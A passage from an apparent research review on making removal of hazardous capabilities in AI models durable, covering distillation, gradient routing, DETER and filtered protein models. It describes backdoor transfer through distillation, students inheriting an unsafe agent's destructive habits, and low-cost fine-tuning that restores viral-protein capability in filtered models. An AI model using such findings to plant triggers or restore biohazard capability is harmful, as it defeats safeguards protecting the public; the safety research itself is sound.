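where η is the learning rate. The component of this step along d is proportional to ‖J·d‖², which can't be negative. So the student moves toward the teacher's weights, or at worst not at all in that direction, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives this as a second explanation of why a fresh student does not acquire the hidden capability. If so, UNDO is less safe than full distillation, because its student starts from a shrunken copy of the teacher. Training that student to match the teacher on English could then pull its weights back toward values that also supported Korean. Noise might not prevent this. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher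 and student, and the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. That paper did not test UNDO. In the small experiments on UNDO, resistance to relearning increased with α, so any such pull was too weak to cancel the benefit.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the size of the low-rank adapters used for fine-tuning and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on the prompt. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. Afterwards, it did so in 50.4 percent with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent with an empty one. Unlearn-and-Distill updates every weight of a network that shares none with its teacher, so this effect is a minor concern for that method.

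Whether a student inherits its teacher's knowledge matters more here than whether it inherits a favorite animal. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers on material from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC (school science questions). They then distilled the teachers into students using number sequences or answers to unrelated general questions. In some runs the student trained on text the teacher generated, and in others it learned to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers also planted backdoors that made a teacher refuse any request containing a trigger, and checked whether students inherited them.

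The two middle columns below show how many percentage points higher a small Qwen student scored than an identical student whose teacher had not trained on the benchmark. The last column shows how often a Gemma student refused when the prompt contained the most effective trigger. Before distillation, it refused 1.5 percent of the time.

| Distillation method | GPQA advantage | ARC advantage | Triggered refusals |
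|---|---|---|---|
| Generated numbers | 1.5 | 8.9 | 2.0% |
| Probabilities on numbers | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0% |
| Generated answers | 5.1 | 8.0 | 1.5% |
| Probabilities on answers | 4.0 | 7.7 | 85.5% |

The GPQA result for numbers is negligible, because the scores fit a test of 198 questions, on which 1.5 points is three questions. The ARC gains are too large to dismiss for that reason, but most of these results come from a single run, and a student could gain on a multiple-choice test by getting better at the format. If the gains are real, they passed from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher to a 0.6-billion-parameter student, so the transfer didn't require identical weights.

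The backdoor result is clearer, and more worrying for Unlearn-and-Distill because that method relies on matching probabilities. A backdoored teacher refuses only when the trigger is present, so its ordinary answers reveal almost nothing about the backdoor. Its full probabilities reveal much more, at least for a trigger made of common words ("name", "difference" and "many") that also occur separately in the distillation text. By analogy, a teacher's probabilities may reveal gaps in its suppression that its top answers don't show. However, all of these students were already pretrained, so the experiment doesn't show that a network with random weights would inherit the backdoor.

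General habits seem to pass easily from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students trained on filtered records of an unsafe agent took on its destructive habits. In one setting they did so 20 percentage points more often than a control group, with large differences between runs. *Imprinting* (2026) found that a willingness to accept harmful requests can spread through training data that contain neither harmful requests nor refusals. In both papers, however, the teachers still acted on the tendencies they passed on. When Lee and colleagues tested a suppressed ability, the fresh student inherited little of it from a well-suppressed teacher.

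A developer who filters the data and then distills from an unfiltered teacher runs a greater risk of passing on knowledge the filter was meant to remove. Suppose the forget domain is medicine, and the filter misses a page about dairy farming that mentions a vet treating a cow with penicillin. Ordinary training on that page teaches the word "penicillin" in that context. A teacher with medical knowledge might assign penicillin a probability of 40 percent and divide most of the rest among other suitable antibiotics, so the student would learn about drugs the page never names. No text filter can catch this, because the information comes from the teacher's probabilities.

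It is uncertain how much of a hazardous capability would pass from teacher to student. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled students memorize much less of their training data than ordinarily fine-tuned models, and mainly the examples that are easy to memorize, which suggests that rare details transfer poorly. But *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) trained a teacher to write "tha" for "the", and its students copied the mistake. Until someone measures this transfer for a hazardous subject, it is safer to suppress the capability in the teacher before distillation, even when the student's training text has been filtered.

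## Using the unwanted data during pretraining without keeping the capability

Unlearn-and-Distill trains the final network on forget-domain text, but with targets that contain almost no information about the domain. Two other families of methods use such text in pretraining. Gradient routing confines learning from this text to a small part of the network, which the developer deletes before release. Active suppression trains the whole network to predict the text badly. If the capability is as hard to restore after either method as it is after filtering, a developer doesn't have to keep the data out of the training run.

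### Gradient routing and Selective Gradient Masking

Alex Cloud and other researchers introduced the first approach in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Ordinary training computes a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight changes, so any document can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the document. The mask usually consists of ones, which let an update through, and zeros, which block it. The network can still use all its weights to predict the text, and the mask only limits which weights learn from it.

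Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for the forget domain. In their largest experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. These are the removable weights, and all the others are permanent. The developer then sorts the training text into three groups:

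| Training text | Removable weights during prediction | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as forget domain | Active | Removable only |
| Confidently labeled as retain domain | Set to zero | Permanent only |
| Unlabeled | Active | All |

Suppose the forget domain is biology. For an article labeled as biology, the algorithm computes the gradients and then sets those of the permanent weights to zero. For an article in the confident group, such as one about a football club, the algorithm sets the removable weights to zero during prediction, so the permanent weights learn to predict the text without them. An unlabeled article about farming updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero for good and releases the model.

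Cloud's original version blocked the gradients of activations instead of weights, and only in some layers. This changed the gradients of weights in earlier layers, which disrupted training, and it still let forget-domain text update some of the permanent weights. When Shilov and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia, the fully trained model had about the same losses as a filtered model one fifth of the way through training.

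For labeled text, SGTM is close to filtering. The training signal from that text never reaches the weights the developer releases, so any capability the text would have taught counts as never learned, even though the training run included it. SGTM can improve on filtering only where the labels are wrong or missing.

### Why unlabeled text drifts into the removable weights

When a filter misses a document, that document trains the whole model. SGTM doesn't mask unlabeled documents, so they also train the whole model, but much of what it learns from them still collects in the removable weights, an effect called absorption. This probably happens because removable neurons trained on labeled Spanish text, for example, also respond to unlabeled Spanish. The more strongly a neuron responds, the more its outgoing weights change, so the removable weights get large updates. As they become better at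 predicting Spanish, they also leave less error for the permanent weights to correct.

Shilov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They switched off the masks and measured how large an update each text would cause relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly updated the removable weights, and English text mainly updated the permanent ones. But the permanent weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so absorption can't depend on update size alone and probably also depends on the direction of the updates.

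To estimate how much Spanish reached the permanent weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English text plus known amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model after deletion:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training ÷ unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

When the labels missed 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the SGTM model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.7 percent of the missed tokens. For a filter it is 100 percent by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when the labels missed up to 40 percent of the Spanish text, and it fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters.

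These figures may overstate how well the method works. Deleting weights can make a network assign extremely low scores to Spanish words, which raises the loss even if the network retains some ability in Spanish. The researchers corrected the scores before measuring loss for their main results, but not when measuring leakage.

With the correction, SGTM still removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the labels missed some of it. The advantage was largest when the labels caught between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish. A filter that caught all the Spanish worked as well as SGTM and usually left the model slightly better at English. SGTM therefore improves on filtering only when the labels are imperfect, as real labels always are.

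### Recovering biology on Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles, so many articles labeled as other subjects still contained biology. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and one with a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

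After deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1 percent of the compute, while the filtered models matched one trained with 4 to 5 percent. The higher loss was spread over many biology tokens rather than coming from a few extreme failures.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each model matched the unfiltered model's biology loss. They also tested a model narrowed by RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

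| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Restoring the capability after SGTM took seven times as many tokens as after RMU and about as many as after filtering. That was two thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model saw in pretraining, where biology made up 3.7 percent of the corpus, or about 137 million tokens.

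That is far more than the 100,000 to 130,000 medical tokens that undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. Much of the difference probably comes from the format problem described earlier. The Wikipedia test used the same kind of articles as pretraining, so a narrowed model could not catch up just by learning how research papers are written.

SGTM might also have relearned slowly because it was a weaker model overall, with a general loss equivalent to about 5 percent less training compute. Shilov and colleagues tested this by comparing it with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM needed about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model, so general weakness doesn't explain why it relearned slowly. Its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two curves met, which suggests that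 some of the knowledge was only shallowly removed.

This is good evidence that a model can train on forget-domain text and the capability can still be as hard to restore as in a model trained on filtered data. But the evidence comes from a small model and only from loss, because models of this size do too poorly on tests such as WMDP for their scores to be informative. Biology also made up a larger share of the corpus than a hazardous subject probably would.

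In its strict form, SGTM makes poor use of the biology text. Even before deletion, the full model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15 percent of the compute. When the researchers gave the model more removable neurons and let biology text update some of the permanent weights, this figure rose to 70 percent, but the figure after deletion also rose, from 1 percent to 12 percent. A developer who wants both a knowledgeable model and a narrow one from the same run therefore has to trade one against the other.

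### GRAM: several modules in one model

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, to produce both kinds of model. In each layer, GRAM adds small groups of neurons called modules to the main group, or core. Each module serves one domain. In the main experiments, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of the combined layer is

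h_out = core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(h_in)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. All domains share the core and the rest of the network, including the attention heads.

When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both the shared weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module, but updates the shared weights only with a chosen probability. On general text, training always updates the shared weights and sometimes turns on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are on.

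The probability determines how much forget-domain signal reaches the weights that remain after deletion. Roland and colleagues varied the probability in models with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four of the 48 story topics assigned to modules. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means matching an ordinary model.

| Chance that shared weights learn from the four topics | Other topics | Module kept | Module deleted | Deleted, then fine-tuned |
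|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

If the shared weights are always trained on the four topics, deleting the modules has much less effect, and a short fine-tuning run restores almost all of the capability. Much of the protection therefore comes from keeping the training signal away from the shared weights, and adding a removable module is not enough by itself. The ratios are high even after deletion because children's stories on different topics share most of their language.

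At a probability of 0.3, GRAM performed close to filtering. Its ratio on deleted topics was 0.77 and rose to 0.86 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.78 and 0.87 for models trained separately on filtered data. For an entropy-maximization method applied after pretraining, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98 after fine-tuning. In one example, the model continued a story about a boy named Samuel who hears a strange whirring outside his home. It wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

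The match held in an 800-million-parameter model trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. In this experiment, the probability was 0.5, so half of the updates from virology text also reached the shared weights. One GRAM run reproduced the performance of five separately filtered models about equally well on general text, retained domains and removed domains. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM also performed similarly to a model trained only on general text and virology. At 5 billion parameters, it did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients at that size.

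Roland and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, repeating the text up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, while fine-tuning mostly reversed entropy maximization. However, this test measures how much of the capability a fixed amount of text brings back, not how much text a full recovery takes. That amount also shrinks relative to the pretraining data as models grow, from about a fifth of the virology text for the 50-million-parameter model to 0.2 percent for the 5-billion-parameter model, which partly explains the larger models' greater resistance. Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

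Switchable capabilities may not require training on the forget domains throughout pretraining. Roland and colleagues also trained a core model on filtered text, froze it, and then trained a low-rank adapter for each domain. Removing an adapter leaves exactly the filtered model. This simpler method performed about as well as GRAM in most tests, but GRAM has two advantages. Its modules work well together, whereas multiple adapters interfere with one another. GRAM also works better when labels are missing. It beat filtering with half the labels missing because it activates and updates all modules on unlabeled text and relies on absorption to determine what each one learns.

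In that experiment, the labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, and a module may not absorb a kind of virology text that no labeled example resembles. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests such systematic blind spots in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But it uses reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and adds adapters to a frozen pretrained model, so it concerns behavior learned after pretraining. It is still unknown whether absorption overcomes a pretraining classifier's blind spots.

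### Deleting a module versus switching it off

A developer can delete a GRAM module before publishing the weights, or keep it on a server and turn it on only for some customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that gets the virology module while other users don't. One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of modules turned on or off. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

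Only deleting the module narrows the model durably. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number that they gradually raised from 0 to 1. The capability rose smoothly to about the level of an ordinary model, with a compute ratio of 0.98 for virology, while general performance stayed the same. Anyone who has a copy of the model with the module switched off but not deleted can therefore restore the capability without training. If such a model runs on a server, the protection depends on keeping the weights secret and the settings correct.

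If the developer keeps a copy of a deleted module, that copy remains sensitive. The module was trained with the published core, so a leaked copy would presumably work with it immediately. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has only 49 million weights and would be easy to copy. A developer who publishes the core should either destroy the deleted module or guard it as carefully as a full model. Filtering doesn't create a separate module that could restore the capability if leaked.

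### DETER: training against the domain

Gradient routing keeps forget-domain updates out of the permanent weights as far as possible. Glarou and Jaggi do the opposite in DETER, the method their paper is named after, and use the forget domain to update the whole network in the wrong direction. They begin with the document filter described earlier, which removes the most medical 20 percent of the corpus. The top quarter of the removed text then supplies negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these examples. In its simplest form, the step is

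θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_medical(θ)

where θ is the weights, η is the current learning rate, L_medical is the loss on medical text, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The plus sign makes medical text harder to predict, and the ordinary steps in between maintain performance on everything else. The extra steps add about 2 percent to the training compute.

Ordinary training and suppression need separate momentum, the running average of past gradients that smooths each update. When they shared momentum in a 113-million-parameter model, loss on non-medical biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the suppression was no more durable.

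The table gives the number of PubMed tokens each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss, the same measure of recovery as in the earlier comparison of filters.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | DETER | Ratio | DETER tokens as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 | 0.010% |
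| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.010% |

At the largest size, recovering the capability took more than 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone. As models grew, the number of tokens needed to undo DETER, as a share of pretraining, fell by less than half, a much smaller drop than for filtering. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes less than a minute on one data-center GPU.

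The ratio of 20 also exaggerates the difference, because the baseline is so low. Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the filtered model matched the unfiltered one after two or three steps, probably by learning the format of the papers and little medicine.

Tests on medical questions support this reading. Before fine-tuning, the filtered 521-million-parameter model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. Once fine-tuning had made the two models equal on PubMed text, the gap was 1.54, so the filtered model had regained none of its missing ability to answer medical questions. The DETER model's gap shrank from 5.33 to 2.32 over its longer fine-tuning but was still larger than the filtered model's, so by this measure it had not recovered the capability either.

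Longer attacks are a better test of durability. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the two largest sizes to 8 and 16 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of pretraining. At the end, the DETER models were still worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone, by a wider margin at the larger size. But they were no worse than models trained with token removal, so on these questions token removal eventually gave about as much protection as adding suppression to a document filter.

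The attacks were fair in that Glarou and Jaggi searched over learning rates and schedules and kept the fastest recovery for each model. But the tests were narrow, because all the recovery text came from PubMed, each model came from a single pretraining run, and the researchers didn't exhaustively test other ways of modifying the weights.

### Ignorance or resistance to learning?

A model can be slow to learn medicine because it knows little about the subject or because its weights have become hard to train on it. The DETER models start out knowing little medicine because they train on a filtered corpus, but that doesn't explain how badly they predict medical text. At a billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed text was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, while the DETER model's was 8.04 above. This means the DETER model typically gave the correct token about 1/3,000 of the probability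 that the unfiltered model did. The DETER model must be distinguishing medical text from general text, since its performance on general text hardly suffers.

Models with a higher initial loss are not always harder to restore, so the distance the loss has to fall doesn't fully explain why recovery takes longer. When a 224-million-parameter model shared momentum between training and suppression, its PubMed loss rose by 25.2, compared with 8.1 when momentum was separate. Yet the model with shared momentum needed only 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone, while the one with separate momentum needed 3.4 times as much. Most of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

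Filtering works best from the start of pretraining, but DETER was harder to undo when suppression began later. At 521 million parameters, starting 60 percent of the way through pretraining raised the ratio to filtering from 13.5 to 16.0, though it did more damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network has to learn enough about medicine to form distinct representations of it before suppression can target them.

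Starting to use the unwanted data after pretraining seems to be too late. Gradient ascent on the same documents, applied to the finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, increased the fine-tuning needed by only 6 percent. The comparison with DETER is uneven, though, because the researchers had to keep gradient ascent mild to avoid damaging general performance. It raised PubMed loss by only 0.47, compared with 11.1 for DETER.

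They also tried training the model to appear ignorant by matching the predictions of its own checkpoint from 5 percent of the way through pretraining. At 113 million parameters, this took 1.4 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone. Gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from correct answers, took 1.8 to 2 times as much as filtering alone, with a similar increase in general loss.

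The evidence favors the view that the DETER models resist learning as well as lacking the knowledge, although Glarou and Jaggi leave the mechanism open. The difference matters because an attacker can remove ignorance only by supplying the missing knowledge, whereas resistance may depend on how the weights are arranged. The experiments on rescaled Deep Ignorance models showed that models with identical outputs can learn at very different speeds. Fine-tuning the DETER models on an unrelated subject would help show whether they are slow to learn only medicine.

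*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) deliberately tries to make a model resist learning a forbidden domain. The method briefly trains the model on text from that domain and identifies the neurons whose inputs rise. It then pushes those inputs far below zero, where the usual activation functions are almost flat. Almost no gradient passes back through the flat region, so further training on the domain barely changes the weights that feed those neurons. This seal makes the knowledge harder to acquire whether or not the model already has some of it, but it depends on a property of the released network that anyone with the weights can change.

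### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen a filter by teaching their models false information about the filtered subject. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the biology papers from the WMDP collection in two ways. One version contained errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice. The other changed the text radically and filled it with references to high-school cell biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the second phase of pretraining, in addition to filtering.

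Training on the false documents didn't work. Judging by multiple-choice tests, the models perhaps learned the hazard-related biology slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but they resisted other attacks no better than filtered models. The false documents often raised scores on the biology tests instead of lowering them. This surprised the researchers, because an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had succeeded.

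They suspect that the documents taught the models enough biological language to guess answers from superficial clues. Claude had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent set of false claims. If a virus enters cells through receptor A in one document and receptor B in another, training on both is unlikely to teach the model either claim.

A model that trains on false biology documents still gets better at predicting biology text, including its vocabulary, its style and the kinds of claims papers make. Most of that is equally useful for predicting true papers, so an attacker only has to correct the details. DETER's gradient ascent, by contrast, penalizes the model for predicting the real text at all. This may be why DETER slowed relearning while the false documents barely did, but the experiments also differed in model size, subject, tests and length of fine-tuning.

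## What it costs to teach the missing capability

O'Brien and colleagues stopped fine-tuning before their filtered models had caught up with the unfiltered one, so their experiment gives only a lower limit on the fine-tuning needed to teach the missing capability. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, kept training until the capability came back. Their October 2026 study used models of proteins instead of text, and the training cost under 80 dollars for the largest model.

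### Keeping viruses out of biological models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. A protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters in millions of these strings. This teaches it a good deal about which changes a protein tolerates and which parts of the chain touch when it folds. Protein designers want this knowledge, but the same knowledge about viral proteins could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

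Biological models are small, and developers usually publish their weights, so several developers have relied on data filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins, which made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse elsewhere. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

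It is unclear how durable this safeguard is. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes and improved some of the capabilities of concern. But they had no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the lost performance returned. Filtering may also remove less knowledge than intended. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations*, built a test suite for biological models, and Scale, a company that took part in that work, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models like Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it.

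Maiwald and colleagues trained the unfiltered twins themselves, using the architecture of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The data came from a public database of about 50 million sequences, each representing a cluster of similar proteins. Every model trained on 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did.

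| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins of viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

At 3 billion parameters, they could afford only the unfiltered model and the two broadest filters.

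They tested the models in three ways. The first test measured the ordinary loss on hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not seen. The second, mutation effect prediction, compared the model's ranking of mutations with a ranking based on laboratory measurements of how those mutations change the way a protein works. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. This test used 31 experiments with viral proteins and 186 with others. The third, contact prediction, used a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal attention weights which amino acids touch in the folded protein, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain.

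The table compares models trained without viral proteins (the second filter above) with their unfiltered twins.

| Parameters | Extra loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation, viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An extra loss of 0.173 means that the probability the filtered model assigns to the correct amino acid is typically about 84 percent of the unfiltered model's. On contact prediction, the filtered models lost 1.6 percentage points of precision at 150 million parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size.

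The gap grows with model size because the unfiltered models improve faster. From the smallest size to the largest, their correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. On non-viral mutations, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Text models show the same pattern, as Rathi and Radford found for medicine.

This filter harms the model's performance on some viruses much more than on others. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for more than three quarters of the extra loss at 3 billion parameters. For influenza A, the extra loss at 650 million parameters was only 0.008. The filter tended to do the most damage where the unfiltered model had been good, which makes sense, since it can't take away a skill the model would not have acquired. A developer who wants a model to be bad at influenza in particular would therefore learn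 little from the average over all viruses.

### From exaFLOPs to dollars

To restore the capability, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins. They compared each model with its unfiltered twin every 500 steps (about 131 million tokens), up to 5,000 steps, but tested the largest model at only four checkpoints. Because recovery falls somewhere between two checkpoints, they report the amount of training needed as a range.

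They measure the computation in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. An H100, a common data-center GPU, can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the number format they used. Real training never reaches that speed, and they assume 34 percent of it. In one hour, a GPU then performs

0.34 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10^18 operations

or 1.21 exaFLOPs. The most expensive recovery took at most 24 exaFLOPs, which comes to 24 ÷ 1.21, or about 20 hours. At 4 dollars an hour, that is 79 dollars.

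The next table shows the same conversion for each model size. It covers the models with the broadest filter and one slow group of proteins, those of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The token counts follow from the checkpoints.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Cost | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.13 billion | under 0.04% |
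| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.0–1.5 | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

Restoring capability on the proteins that worry biosecurity experts cost less. The 650-million-parameter model caught up on officially listed dangerous pathogens after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, which cost $4 to $6. It had caught up on other human-infecting viruses and on influenza A by the first checkpoint, for at most $2. Restoring mutation effect prediction in the largest model cost $16 to $23.

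The human-infecting group had by far the largest gap and still recovered within 500 steps, so the training needed to close a gap depends on how quickly the missing material can be learned as well as on the gap's size. Retroviruses dominate that group, and the unfiltered models predict them better than any other viral family, so they are probably easy to learn from a modest number of examples.

The recovery was close to complete. Each recovered model trailed its unfiltered counterpart by more than 0.05 in correlation on at most two of 45 viral-protein experiments from a second benchmark. When the researchers gave the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models the same further training on mutation data, their average correlations on held-out viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. At 650 million parameters, recovery raised loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, a small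 increase next to the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in viral loss that it closed.

Even data that the filter allows can help a little. Training on mutation measurements for non-viral proteins alone raised the filtered 3-billion-parameter model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score at the end of pretraining. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's gain came from getting better at the task for proteins in general.

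By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or 19,000 dollars at the same prices. Anyone with the public database and that much money could train a virus-capable model of this kind from scratch. Releasing a filtered model is safer than releasing an unfiltered one, but starting from the filtered model's published weights would still cut the cost to under 80 dollars.

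These figures come from one architecture and one pretraining run per model. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of attack and think more efficient ones are plausible. But they trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and the gap was still widening when they stopped, so restoring the capability in a fully trained model would probably be harder. They also stress that their scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

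### Does a larger model cost more to restore?

For the protein models, the cost of computing rises with model size, from cents to tens of dollars. It also rises for Glarou and Jaggi's text models. Their largest model, nine times the size of the smallest, needed nearly the same number of tokens to undo the filters, but each token took about nine times as much computation.

Rathi and Radford found that recovering a filtered capability took less training relative to pretraining as models grew, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that it took more. If Rathi and Radford are right, filtering gets weaker relative to the amount of pretraining, and a developer planning a very large model would have less reason to rely on it.

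Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different denominators. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so the share is proportional to the number of tokens recovery takes. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, which lowers the share as models grow, even if recovery takes somewhat more tokens.

As a rough recalculation, suppose the 3-billion-parameter protein model had still trained on 315 billion tokens, but the smaller models had trained on amounts proportional to their size, about 68 billion tokens at 650 million parameters and 16 billion at 150 million. If recovery had taken the same number of tokens as before, the shares would have been 1.7 to 2.5 percent at 150 million parameters, 1.3 to 1.5 percent at 650 million, and 0.25 to 0.42 percent at 3 billion. The share would then fall as model size increased, reversing the original trend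 and agreeing with Rathi and Radford's.

A model that trains for less time has a smaller gap to close, so the assumption is not quite right. At 650 million parameters, the gap from the broadest filter was 0.058 after 52 billion tokens and 0.147 after 315 billion. But even if the smaller gap halved the tokens needed at that size, the share would be about 0.7 percent, still well above the largest model's. The different token budgets are therefore probably enough to explain why the shares moved in opposite directions.

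They don't explain why the token counts themselves grew at such different rates. In the protein models, the count rose at least sevenfold between 35 million and 650 million parameters. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, it rose by less than half. A larger model learns more from each fine-tuning token, but filtering also leaves it with more to catch up on. Maiwald and colleagues observed both effects and expected the faster learning to outweigh the larger gap, but the gap had the greater effect.

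In text, the two effects roughly cancelled, possibly because the models were partly learning the format of research papers, which takes few tokens at any model size. The protein models had no new format to learn.

The protein trend is also less certain for the largest model. That model had so few checkpoints that its range, 0.79 to 1.31 billion tokens, contains the whole range for the 650-million-parameter model, so the token count may have stopped rising on the loss measure. On mutation effect prediction, the number of steps did keep rising, from between 500 and 1,000 to between 1,000 and 1,500.

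Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but the model would have to be very large or the number of training tokens would have to rise steeply. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens would take about 780 exaFLOPs, or $2,600 on the same assumptions. Ten times as many tokens would cost $26,000, which would be too expensive for a hobbyist but not for a funded group.

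### The price of the data

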